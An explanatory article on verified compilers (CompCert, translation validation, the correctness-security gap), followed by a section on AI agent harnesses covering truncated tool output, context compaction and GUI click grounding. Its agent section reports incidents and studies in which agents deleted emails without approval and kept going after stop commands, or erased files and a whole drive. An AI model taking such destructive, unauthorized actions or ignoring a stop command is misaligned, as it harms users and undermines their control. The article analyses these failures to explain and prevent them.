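Requiring a compiled program to have exactly the same behaviors as its source is too strict for C. Suppose a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" and the other "b". C does not fix the order of the calls, so the source has two possible behaviors, printing "ab" or "ba". The compiler picks one order, which backward simulation permits, so the compiled program has only one behavior.

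Even backward simulation is too strict in one case. If a program divides by zero but never uses the result, the source goes wrong. A compiler that removes the useless division produces a program that does not go wrong, which is a behavior the source never had. Leroy therefore restricts the requirement to *safe* programs, those that cannot go wrong:

if wrong ∉ *B*(*S*), then *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

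If every behavior in *B*(*S*) satisfies a specification, every behavior in *B*(*C*) does too, because *B*(*C*) is a subset of *B*(*S*). But a compiled program can satisfy the specification even if the compiler has not preserved the source program's semantics. For example, if the specification is "print a prime number", a compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11.

### Why the easier proof is enough

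A backward proof starts from the machine code and has to relate everything the machine does to the source, even when the machine is halfway through a source operation. A forward proof starts from the source and follows what the compiler did with each statement, which is usually much easier. But a forward proof alone doesn't rule out extra, unwanted behaviors in the compiled program.

Determinism rules out compiled behaviors that the source lacks. Suppose the source program *S* is safe and the compiled program *C* is deterministic, so that *B*(*C*), the set of behaviors of *C*, has exactly one element. *S* has at least one behavior, *b*. By forward simulation, *b* is also in *B*(*C*), so it is the only behavior of *C*. Every behavior of *C* is therefore a behavior of *S*, which is what backward simulation requires.

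CompCert compiles to single-threaded assembly code, which makes no random choices. The argument also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the program's earlier outputs determine the next input.

For the same reason, forward simulation fails at the step where the compiler picks an order. If the source can print "ab" or "ba", the compiled program keeps only one of those two behaviors, so that step needs a separate backward proof. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) therefore recommends forward proofs for the compiler stages that do not make such choices.

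### A simulation diagram for two lines of code

Take a program in the small language from Leroy's lecture notes:

```
x := 1
y := x + 1
```

His example compiler translates it for a simple machine that calculates on a stack, a pile of numbers to which instructions add and from which they remove:

```
0  const(1)     push 1
1  setvar(x)    pop the top number into x
2  var(x)       push the value of x
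3  const(1)     push 1
4  add          pop two numbers, push their sum
5  setvar(y)    pop the top number into y
6  halt
```

The proof needs a rule for when a state of the source program matches a state of the machine. In this example, they match if the machine has reached the first instruction for the next source line, its stack is empty, and the variables have the same values in both states. If both variables start at 0, three pairs of states match.

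| Next source line | Next machine instruction | Variables in both |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0 | x = 0, y = 0 |
| Line 2 | 2 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| None (finished) | 6 | x = 1, y = 2 |

A simulation diagram is a square that connects two neighboring rows. Given a matching pair and one source step, the proof must show that some sequence of machine steps produces the same trace and leads to another matching pair. In the first square, the source step corresponds to two machine instructions. In the second, it corresponds to four, which push 1, push another 1, add them and store 2 in y.

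After instruction 3, the stack holds two numbers, which matches no state of the source program. The forward proof can skip this intermediate state, but a backward proof would have to account for it.

The proof covers all programs by establishing a square for each kind of statement and joining the squares by induction. Optimizations complicate this because they may delete a source step, leaving no machine steps to match it. If the proof allowed this without limit, a source program that loops forever could match a compiled program that never loops. Leroy prevents this by requiring a measure, a quantity that falls with each unmatched source step and cannot fall forever.

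A real compiler works in several stages. If *I* is the program after the first stage, then *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*I*) and *B*(*I*) ⊆ *B*(*S*) imply *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*), so each stage can have its own proof. The part of CompCert that Leroy describes uses six intermediate languages between its input and assembly code.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Leroy treats a compiler as a function Comp that returns either compiled code or an error. A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that

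for all *S* and *C*, if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*), then *C* preserves the semantics of *S*.

The researchers prove this once, and the proof covers every program anyone compiles. The proof does not guarantee that the compiler will accept a given program. A compiler that always returned an error would count as verified, so developers still have to test whether a verified compiler is useful.

*Translation validation* checks each output of a compiler against its source instead of proving the compiler correct. A second program, the validator, takes *S* and *C* and returns "true" if it can establish that *C* preserves the semantics of *S*. No validator can decide this for every pair of programs, so it must reject any translation it cannot confirm, including some correct ones. The validator may itself contain errors, but researchers can prove that it returns "true" only when *C* preserves the semantics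 of *S*. An unverified compiler combined with a validator proved reliable in this way meets Leroy's definition of a verified compiler if it returns an error whenever the validator rejects its output.

Verifying a checker instead of the code that finds an answer is attractive when the answer is easier to check than to find. For example, assigning variables to a processor's few registers takes elaborate heuristics, but checking an assignment is simpler. The CompCert compiler therefore uses unverified code for the heuristics and a verified check on the result. Leroy found validators especially effective for advanced optimizations and proved the simpler stages correct directly.

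Developers can also check the individual rules that a compiler applies. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) discusses a rule for 32-bit integers that replaces `((x << 31) >> 31) + 1` with `~x & 1`. Both expressions give 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. If developers write such rules in a suitable language, an automatic solver can check each rule for all inputs. The code that applies the rules could still contain errors.

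Which method is safer depends partly on whether the proofs about the program and the compiler can be combined. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, quote Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4. Heiser preferred to validate the output of the ordinary compiler GCC because CompCert uses a different logic from the kernel's proofs and might interpret C differently. If the two proofs assume different semantics for the source, together they do not establish that the machine code is correct.

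Heiser later helped develop a verified compiler for a new language, Pancake. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) call validation of each program fragile and say that their compiler makes it unnecessary. These positions are compatible because Pancake has one simple semantics that the team designed for verification. The compiler is proved to produce machine code with exactly the same input and output events as the source if the program has enough stack space. For programs with a suitable structure, the compiler also calculates how much space is enough.

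### If the translator is a neural network

A neural network can also translate code, for instance from C to Rust or from slow machine code to a faster version. None of these sources studies such a translator, but Leroy's definitions indicate what kind of guarantee it could have.

A proof about the network itself would have to cover every source program. Leroy proved the compiler correct rule by rule, with one rule for each kind of statement. A network has numerical weights instead of such rules, so there is no obvious way to construct the proof.

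Translation validation is more promising because the validator needs only the source program and its translation, so it works whether a compiler, a person or a network wrote the translation. If the validator is verified, every translation that passes preserves the semantics of its source, even if the network is usually wrong.

Several things would still be missing in practice:

- **A validator that can follow the changes.** Ordinary compilers can give the validator hints, such as which variables correspond. If a network reorganized a program freely without giving hints, the validator might reject most of its correct translations. The network could instead write a proof for each translation, which would leave the validator only the proof to check.
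- **A semantics for both languages.** Zhao and colleagues point out that Rust still has no complete formal specification, so "preserves the semantics" is not yet fully defined for a translation from C to Rust.
- **A formal source.** If a person asks for a program in English, there is no set *B*(*S*) with which to compare *B*(*C*). The validator can compare a program only with a specification or another program.

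Randomness also requires care if developers build the network into a compiler like CompCert, which is written mostly in Coq, a tool for writing programs together with proofs about them. A Coq function always returns the same result for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé show that if developers connect Coq to outside code that breaks this rule, Coq can prove that two calls give equal results when they actually differ. A network that samples its answers would break the rule, so the proofs would have to assume that each call could return a different result.

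### A secret that stays in memory

Even a perfectly correct compiler can remove something the programmer needed. Vu, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations*, give an example from cryptography. A function keeps a secret in a temporary buffer and overwrites it with zeros before returning:

```c
void process_sensitive(void) {
    uint8_t secret[32];
    /* ... use the secret ... */
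    memset(secret, 0, sizeof(secret));
}
```

The programmer wants to prevent an attacker who later obtains a copy of the memory from finding the secret. The compiler can undo this protection in three steps:

1. The buffer ceases to exist when the function returns, so no valid C program can read it afterwards.
2. The compiler has a built-in definition of `memset`, and therefore treats the call as 32 bytes of writing to the buffer.
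3. Nothing reads those bytes again. Such writes are *dead stores*, and an optimization called dead-store elimination removes them to save time.

The secret then stays in memory until other data happens to overwrite it. *The Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (Shivarpatna Venkatesh, Handadi and Mory, 2019) shows the same effect in assembly code from the compiler Clang. The example program sets a key to 0xDEADBEEF, uses it and then sets it to zero. The compiled code includes the instruction that writes 0xDEADBEEF but not the one that writes zero.

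The compiler has not made an error, because the function's trace is the same with or without the erasure. *B*(*C*) = *B*(*S*) therefore holds, which is the strictest condition. Leroy's lecture notes include a correctness proof for an optimization of this kind. In that proof, two states match if they agree on every *live* variable, meaning one whose current value the program may still use. The erased variable is not live, so the proof allows the secret to remain in the optimized program even though the source has replaced it with zeros.

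Programmers try to hide the purpose of the erasure from the compiler. Some put the erasure in a separate file, which works until someone turns on an option that optimizes all the files together. Others call `memset` through a pointer that the compiler must assume can change at any time. The 2011 C standard added a function for secure erasure, `memset_s`, but made it optional, and Shivarpatna Venkatesh and colleagues report that few systems support it.

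Vu and colleagues instead make the compiler preserve the erasure. The programmer marks a point at which certain memory must hold certain values, such as 32 zeros in the buffer. The compiler treats the mark as an operation that uses those values and that it cannot inspect, so it can no longer classify the writes as dead. In effect, the mark adds those values to the program's observable behavior. Vu and colleagues implemented this in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, with almost no changes to its individual optimizations.

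Zhao and colleagues had to make a similar addition for device drivers. A driver controls hardware by writing to particular memory addresses, but the existing compiler proofs treated memory as private to the program. Pancake therefore has special operations for shared memory, which appear in the trace along with other input and output.

### A check that disappears

The C standard distinguishes *unspecified* behavior, where it allows several possibilities, from *undefined* behavior, where it imposes no requirements. The order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments is unspecified, so *B*(*S*) has more than one element. Integer overflow is undefined, so a program that overflows goes wrong.

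Suppose a programmer wants to add 1 to a number but return −1 if the result would be too large:

```c
int next(int n) {
    if (n + 1 < n) return -1;
    return n + 1;
}
```

The programmer expects the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, to wrap around to −2,147,483,648 when the processor adds 1. The sum would then be smaller than *n*, so the check would catch the overflow.

For every *n* except the largest, *n* + 1 is greater than *n*, so the check's condition is false. For the largest *n*, the addition overflows, and C allows any result. The compiler can therefore treat the condition as always false and delete the whole line. The remaining code may return −2,147,483,648 for the one input the check was supposed to catch.

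Semantic preservation does not prevent this because it applies only to safe programs. Barrière and colleagues describe CompCert's theorem as allowing a compiled program to "improve" on a source program that goes wrong. The compiled program still produces the events that came before the undefined operation, but the theorem does not restrict what it does next.

Here the programmer can express the intent in valid C by comparing *n* with the largest integer before adding. The language could also define the result of overflow. Leroy describes the part of CompCert that starts from Cminor, an intermediate language in which integer addition wraps around. A check like this one has a definite meaning in Cminor, and the later stages have to preserve it. Pancake has no undefined behavior.

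A semantics that describes the world inaccurately can also make a useful check look unnecessary. Programs request memory with the function `malloc`, which returns a "null" value when none is available, and careful programmers check for it. In CompCert's semantics, memory is unlimited, so `malloc` never fails. Monniaux and Boulmé note that a verified optimization could in theory delete the null check as pointless, though they know of no optimization in CompCert that does so. Such a deletion would be a case of the model gap, because the proof would rely on unlimited memory, which real computers don't have.

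### Correct but insecure

Researchers use the term *correctness-security gap* for cases in which a compiler meets the usual standard of correctness but defeats a security property. The programmer who wrote `memset` wanted no copy of the secret to remain. The C source contains a command to write zeros, but C's semantics don't cover an attacker reading old memory. The source code therefore seems to express the programmer's intent, but its formal meaning already lacked that intent before compilation made the loss visible.

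Timing can create the same problem. Cryptographic code often needs to take the same time whatever the secret is, since an attacker may be able to learn the secret from differences in running time. A programmer can avoid branches that depend on the secret, but a compiler may add one because it is faster. The compiler is allowed to do this because the outputs stay the same and running time does not count as observable behavior.

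*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of a broader category, compiler-introduced security bugs. Each example must meet three criteria. The compiler must cause the failure or materially contribute to it. The failure must change what the program does or remove a protection the developer requested. The change must affect something relevant to security, such as memory safety or confidentiality.

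The researchers started with 35,711 reports from the public bug trackers of GCC and LLVM. For 2,036 of these, they could assemble a complete C program and its translation into LLVM's intermediate language at four optimization levels. They then used a keyword score and a language model to find reports that might concern security, and kept the 429 programs that both methods selected.

Two undergraduates who had taken a compiler course labeled every program independently. They agreed on 369 (86%), and a doctoral researcher decided the other 60. The dataset has 280 compiler-introduced security bugs and 149 programs that resemble them but fail at least one test. In one of the 280, the developer asked the compiler to add checks for reading past the end of an array. The compiler added the check when the program read an element directly, but left it out when the program took the element's address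 and then read from it.

Most of the 280 probably do not illustrate the correctness-security gap. The largest classes are memory safety (44), data integrity (41) and errors in tracking which object a pointer refers to (40). Many of these appear to be ordinary compiler errors with security consequences, which a proof of semantic preservation would rule out. The classes closest to the examples above are undefined behavior that compilation makes more dangerous (25) and the handling of sensitive data (8). Missing runtime protections, such as the array check, account for another 28. Developers request these protections with a compiler option, so they are not part of C's semantics either. These counts are rough, because the reviewers initially chose the same class for only 58.7% of the programs.

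The counts also don't measure how common such bugs are. The selection favored reports with security-related words, and several programs can come from the same report. The 429 programs have only 283 different report numbers.

### Where CompCert's bugs were

An error in the trusted computing base, which a proof relies on without checking, can lead to wrong machine code even if the proof is valid. Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's trusted computing base and the bugs found in CompCert and two extended versions of it.

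| Trusted part | What it does | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified parts of the front end | Turn the text of a C file into the formal program where the proof begins | Two bugs in unusual cases |
| Semantics of C and assembly | Define what the source and compiled programs mean | A few subtle errors |
| Coq and the software that makes its programs executable | Check the proof and produce the working compiler | None known to make CompCert produce wrong code |
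| Expansion and printing of assembly | Turn the verified result into a text file of processor instructions | Most of the bugs |

None of the bugs was in the verified parts. One front-end bug involved a program with two arrays of the same name, one with three elements and one with four. CompCert used the wrong one to calculate the size of a third array, making it one byte too short. The verified stages would then have accurately translated the program with this error in it.

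The verified part of CompCert produces a data structure that represents assembly instructions. Unverified code then prints each instruction as text. In one bug, this code printed the inputs of a combined multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. In an extended version of CompCert, it printed "and" where the verified result contained "nand", its negation. Both instructions are rare, so normal use did not reveal the bugs.

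The same stage replaces some single commands with sequences of real instructions. One such command copies a block of memory. On four processor families, a faulty test for whether two registers were the same led to incorrect code. The assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, accepted this code without an error.

Monniaux and Boulmé also found several mistakes in the lists of registers that these sequences overwrite. The mistakes did no harm at the time because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. An added optimization that relied on the lists could have been proved correct and still led the compiler to produce wrong code.

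These are ordinary programming errors, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend the usual remedies, such as testing every instruction and every case. They observe that academic researchers often try to remove Coq's conversion software from the trusted base, although they know of no CompCert bug that came from it. They also say that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. CompCert has fewer features and users than GCC, which probably explains some of the difference, but not where the bugs were.

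### Proofs that reach the hardware

CompCert's proof stops at assembly code, so its users have to trust the assembler, the linker that combines compiled files, and the processor. Pancake's compiler produces machine code itself, with a proof based on a detailed model of the processor's instructions. The proof assumes that the physical processor behaves like the model, and its main theorem does not yet fully cover drivers, which other software can enter at several points.

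Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove that a processor design matches such a model. Their processor executes part of RISC-V, a public instruction set. Like commercial processors, it works on several instructions at once and predicts which way a branch will go. The researchers prove that it computes the right results and that its timing, clock cycle by clock cycle, reveals only what a written contract permits. For example, the contract allows timing to depend on which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it uses, but not on the data stored there.

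The contract addresses the timing part of the correctness-security gap because its semantics specify both the result of each instruction and what an observer may learn from its timing.

Lau and colleagues combine the processor proof with a verified tool that checks whether a program keeps secrets out of everything the contract allows to leak. They applied it to an implementation of the Salsa20 cipher, compiled with standard, unverified tools. Because the tool checks the machine code, a compiler error cannot invalidate the result. The theorem covers only confidentiality, not whether the code encrypts correctly, and the researchers have not connected their proof to a verified compiler.

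| No longer trusted | Still trusted |
|---|---|
| The processor's design, including its branch predictor and multiplier | A simplified model of memory |
| The compiler, for the claim about timing | A model of the outside world and of what an attacker can observe |
| The contract between hardware and software, once the software proof uses it | Rocq (the new name for Coq) |
| All intermediate specifications | About 200 lines of code that print the design in a standard hardware language |

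The contract is no longer part of the trusted base because the final theorem does not mention it. If the contract were wrong, the proofs above and below it would not fit together. The researchers' first version had such an error because it did not count changes to the processor's interrupt settings as a leak. An interrupt makes the processor jump to an address stored in those settings, so their contents can affect timing. The team could not complete the processor proof until they corrected the contract. Earlier work that verified software without a processor design had missed this leak.

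The code that prints the design is a known weak point, since most of CompCert's bugs were in a similar final step. Lau and colleagues would like to verify this code but know of no suitable formal semantics for the hardware language. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that measure power consumption or tamper with the chip.

A person still has to decide what is secret. For Salsa20, the researchers treated all the data in memory as secret, including the key and the message, and the program as public. If a developer marked a key as public by mistake, the proof would not rule out the processor revealing it.

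## From a model's chosen action to what the software executes

A model chooses tool calls based on a short English description of each tool and its training on similar tools, whereas a compiler translates between two languages whose meanings people have defined in advance. The harness's code determines what each tool does. If that differs from what the description and training suggest, the software can run a call exactly as its programmers intended and still do something other than the action the model chose.

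### One turn of the loop

The harness decides what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop, as Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, describe it. A typical turn runs as follows:

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of the run so far.
2. The model generates text that includes a tool call.
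3. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from that text.
4. The harness checks that the tool exists and that its rules allow the call, then runs it.
5. The environment changes. A file gets new contents, for example, or a program runs and returns some output and an exit code, a number that is normally 0 for success.
6. The harness shortens the output if it is too long and adds it to the record for the next turn.

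The model's only information about the parsing, the execution and the resulting change is the report that the harness adds to the record. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) accordingly give a harness separate components for acting and observing, alongside others that manage the model's input, control the loop, store files and verify results.

### A gap in both directions

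*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, calls the mismatch between model and harness the "intent-execution gap". "Intent" here means the action the model is trying to take, which may already differ from what the person wants.

Intent is lost at this step when the harness executes something other than the action the model chose, or when it gives the model an incomplete or misleading account of what happened.

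Suppose a model wants to raise the time limit for downloads from 30 to 60 seconds in this file:

```python
def download(url):
    timeout = 30

def login(user):
    timeout = 30

def backup(disk):
    timeout = 300
```

Suppose a model has to change one timeout in a file, and it calls an editing tool with the old text `timeout = 30` and the new text `timeout = 60`. If the harness replaces every match, it also changes the timeout for logins. The timeout for backups goes from 300 to 600, because `timeout = 30` matches the first part of `timeout = 300`. The tool then reports success, and the model continues as if only the intended line had changed.

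The same edit can also lead to the upward failure. The model runs the project's tests, and one now fails because of the backup limit. The output is long, and the harness cuts out the part that names the failing test. If nothing else in the report shows a failure, the model may conclude that its change worked.

### Rules for edits and reports

Gupta and colleagues built a harness called Simple Strands Agent (SSA) to narrow the gap between the action a model chooses and what the software executes. Its main rules cover edits and shell commands (text commands to the operating system).

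| Rule | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| The harness ties each edit to neighboring lines | The model includes `def download(url):` in the old text, which identifies one place |
| It rejects partial-line and duplicate matches, and explains why | The first call changes nothing, and the model can send a more precise one |
| It returns a diff, a list of the lines removed and added | The model can see whether only the download limit changed |
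| It returns a command's status, exit code, output and error text | The model can see that the test run failed |
| It clips long output in the middle | The summary at the end of the test output survives |

Even with these rules, a command's exit code doesn't always show whether it succeeded. In the Bash shell, `pytest | tail -3` runs a project's tests and shows the last three lines of output. By default, the exit code comes from `tail`, so it is 0 even if a test failed. Conversely, the search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing, even though that may be the result the agent wanted. Gupta and colleagues had to separate such harmless codes from real tool errors in their analysis.

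According to the editing tool's description, the old text must match "EXACTLY", but the harness accepts differences in spaces and indentation. This saves the model from retrying an edit because of a stray space. However, indentation can change what a Python program does, so the returned diff is still worth checking.

A model can also misuse a tool that works as described. SSA gives Grok 4.2 a tool called `file_write`, which can only create new files inside the project folder. About 44% of Grok's calls to it failed on one benchmark. In roughly three quarters of the failures, Grok tried to write a temporary script outside the project, and in the rest it tried to overwrite an existing file. The harness reported these errors, so Grok could recover by trying again.

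### What matching the published scores shows

Gupta and colleagues tested 38 models from seven families on four benchmarks of programming and command-line work, running each model five times on each benchmark it attempted. This produced about 154,000 trajectories, or records of individual runs. They could compare SSA's result with a published score, usually the developer's own, for 66 combinations of model and benchmark. SSA's result was statistically consistent with the published score in 44 cases, higher in 17, and lower in five.

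They conclude that failures to reproduce published scores are "in large part harness friction". The comparison shows that one fairly simple harness can do about as well as the setups behind the published scores, but it doesn't establish that harness friction caused the earlier shortfalls. That would require running the same models with SSA's rules switched off, and the appendices report no such ablation for the edit rules or the clipping.

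Several other features of SSA could have raised the scores. The researchers used high reasoning settings where developers recommended them, gave model families different tools, and told some Claude models to aim for a large number of tool calls. They used the trajectories mainly to compare how models work, and did not separate the effects of these features.

Some of the 17 higher scores are also inflated, because the public version of the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark let agents look up later versions of the code, including the correct fix. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% against a published 53.4%, but only 50.6% after the researchers removed the later versions. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from 57.8% to 43.4%, just below its published 44.3%. The same leak may have raised the published scores, so it is unclear which harness was better.

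The best evidence that the gap can lower scores is a fault described in the last appendix. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b separates its reasoning, tool calls and final answer with special markers. Sometimes a marker was misplaced, and the software serving the model included it in the tool's name. In one run, the model tried to read 41 lines of a file, and the harness rejected the garbled name. The stray marker was not visible to the model, so it treated the error as its own misuse of the tool. After a second attempt failed, it ran a search instead and never read those lines.

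Gupta and colleagues changed the software to treat a garbled call as an error and ask the model for a new one before anything entered the record. The model's score on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems, rose from 42% to 64.6%, compared with an official score of 62%. The model and the rest of the setup stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the fault caused the shortfall. The result concerns the parsing of tool calls, so it provides little evidence of how much the edit rules or clipping contribute.

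Pan and colleagues also tested one model, GPT-5.4 mini, with three versions of the same harness design. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it solved 36.0% with the original program code, 57.3% when the design was given as an ordinary written instruction, and 53.9% when a separate runtime carried out that instruction. The original code had been optimized for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain part of its low score. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, three versions of another harness scored within two percentage points of each other. A harness can therefore affect results a great deal or very little, and comparing whole harnesses does not show which part is responsible.

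### Output that never reaches the model

Harnesses differ widely in how they shorten tool output. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined the truncation code in seven agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building harnesses. langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters, which can remove the most useful part of a test program's output because the summary is often printed last. smolagents deletes the middle of any output above 20,000 characters, which preserves the summary but can remove the first error in a long log. Three frameworks do not cut tool output at all, so the loss happens later, when the model's input fills up.

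The same study reintroduced known defects into a repaired harness while keeping the model, tools and task fixed. The agent had to diagnose problems from detailed records of a computer's activity. With one defect, it lost the results of a median of 27 calls per run, or 40% of the total. The number of calls rose from 53 to 68, but the agent still named the cause in all 15 runs, presumably because it could ask for the missing information again.

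A notice that output is missing can help the agent recover. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation notices in only 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%), but these were spread over 367 of 600 runs. When the notice included a suggested remedy, such as a narrower search, the agent's next action narrowed the request 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice mentioned only the missing text. There were just 50 notices without a suggested remedy, and they may have appeared in different situations, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

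To test the effect of a length limit, researchers need a record of what the harness removed. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 programming tasks and at first concluded that truncation did not explain the differences in cost between harnesses. The researchers later withdrew that conclusion because their logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so they could not tell whether any output had reached even the lower limit.

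### Instructions lost in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long run approaches that limit, many harnesses have a model summarize it, then discard the original and continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, adds another translation, because the model summarizes the person's request along with the rest of the record.

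In 2026, Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't take action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. According to *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), the agent's memory system had dropped the second half of the instruction. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut the process down by hand.

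In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a test mailbox. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. After about 100,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), the harness compacted the record. The agent then received a scripted instruction to continue, which did not authorize any deletions.

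| Condition | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the restriction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the restriction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the restriction was missing from the summary. That is a deletion rate of 37% without the restriction and 8% with it. Losing the restriction makes a violation more likely, but the agent often deletes nothing even without it.

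Repeating the restriction did not completely solve the problem, possibly because the summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. The restored restriction then conflicted with a false account of what the user wanted.

In the first section's terms, this information was dropped, since a summary has room for "don't act until I tell you to." Wang and colleagues call such instructions *side constraints*. Removing one doesn't change the main goal, but it does change which ways of pursuing that goal are acceptable. A summary written to help the agent continue its task can therefore look complete without these constraints.

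Across a larger set of tests, the compaction methods kept 17% of side constraints on average. The average was low partly because the tests inserted constraints into long conversations that were often about something else. But no method kept more than 28.6% of even the constraints that occurred naturally in software bug reports. In one set of conversations, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the conversations grew longer.

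Frontier models do better but still lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded. In one benchmark, the agent must rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. The first message sets three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the summary was missing about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The result covers only two programs, and another model judged whether each summary contained the rules.

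Task scores did not reveal the loss. For the two models with million-token context windows, compacting earlier or later made little difference to performance. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent's work remains on disk, where the agent can reread it, while the rules exist only in the conversation. Similarly, *When the harness decides success* (2026) hypothesizes that losing history can make an agent fail if it cannot observe a lost fact again, and otherwise only adds effort.

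In ordinary use, people add instructions as they go, so there are more for the agent to lose. In real sessions between users and coding agents, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer who checks only whether the requested features exist could miss the loss of these instructions.

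One remedy is to store side constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts them from the conversation and attaches them to the compacted record. It retained more than 90% of the constraints in their three main settings without changing the model or the summarizer.

### Two destructive commands

Two incidents involving deletions show how an agent's plan can differ from what its commands do. Both accounts come from the affected users and the agents' later explanations, so the deletions are better documented than their causes.

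In the first, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. The moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. The entry links to Gupta's own report on GitHub and to a file described there as a purported record of the session.

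The damage depends on how Windows interprets a move. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` treats the destination as a new name for the file:

```
move a.txt project    # a.txt becomes a file called "project"
move b.txt project    # b.txt can replace that file
```

Windows can treat each move as successful, so the moves' exit codes would not necessarily have warned the agent. The critical loss came earlier, as information passed from the software back to the model. The attempt to create the folder had failed, but the agent believed the folder existed. In a message quoted by Slashdot, the agent said the command had "likely failed silently", but that was a guess. The harness may not have reported the failure, or the model may have misread the report. In either case, listing the folder before moving anything would have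 exposed the problem.

The second incident involved Google's Antigravity, another coding agent. *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, identifies the user as a photographer from Greece who was not a software developer. According to Windows Central, he needed to restart a server, which meant deleting its cache, a store of temporary files. The agent agreed to delete the cache but erased his entire D: drive.

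A report collected by the AI Incident Database gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The `/s` option deletes a folder and everything in it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The OECD entry says the agent bypassed safeguards, but another report in the AI Incident Database says the user had turned on a mode that ran commands without asking him.

In this case, intent was lost between the plan to delete one project folder and the path that the system received. After reading its own logs, the agent attributed this to a "path parsing error", but the published accounts do not establish where the error occurred. The model may have written `d:\` in its tool call, or it may have written the correct path and the harness or the shell misread it, for instance because of a misplaced quotation mark. Checking the tool call's text could catch the first error but might miss the second. To tell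 which occurred, investigators would need the command as the model wrote it and as the shell received it.

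## From a described step to a click on the screen

An agent that works through windows and menus has to turn each described step, such as "click the Slide Transition icon", into a point on the screen. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, call this ability GUI grounding, where GUI stands for graphical user interface. One click usually takes six steps:

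1. The harness takes a screenshot.
2. The harness, or the online service that runs the model, shrinks the image.
3. The model picks the element that fits the described step.
4. The model writes a coordinate for that element, measured in the smaller image.
5. The harness converts the coordinate to the full-size screen.
6. The operating system moves the pointer there and presses the button.

In some agents, one model produces both the plan and the coordinate. In others, a large model called the planner describes the step, and a smaller grounding model supplies the coordinate.

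### What counts as a hit

Benchmarks usually count a click as correct if it falls inside a box that someone has drawn around the target. If the box runs from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂), a click at (*x*, *y*) is a hit when

*x*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*₂ and *y*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *y*₂.

ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 tasks on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, counts a click as correct only if it lands inside the target. It scores all misses the same, so when the target is a Save button, a click one pixel outside it gets the same score as a click on Delete, although only the second could lose someone's work.

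The rule also needs a target to draw a box around, and sometimes there isn't one. Xie and colleagues included 54 instructions without a target in OSWorld-G, their benchmark of 564 tasks. A typical one is to open Firefox when the screen has no Firefox icon. A pair of coordinates can't indicate that the target is missing, so the model has to answer in some other form. Of the existing models they tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ever did. Their own model, Jedi, rarely refused, although its training data included more than 2.6 million instructions paired with the wrong screenshot.

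### Converting a coordinate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also control a Mac. According to its documentation, it shrinks a screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887, a factor of about 2.52 on each side.

Suppose the model picks an icon whose center is at (450, 300) in the smaller image. The same point on the full-size screen is

(450 × 2.52, 300 × 2.52) = (1134, 756).

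A harness that skipped this conversion would miss the target by about 820 pixels. All its clicks would land too far up and to the left, with the error growing toward the bottom-right corner, and none could land beyond the first 40% of the screen's width or height.

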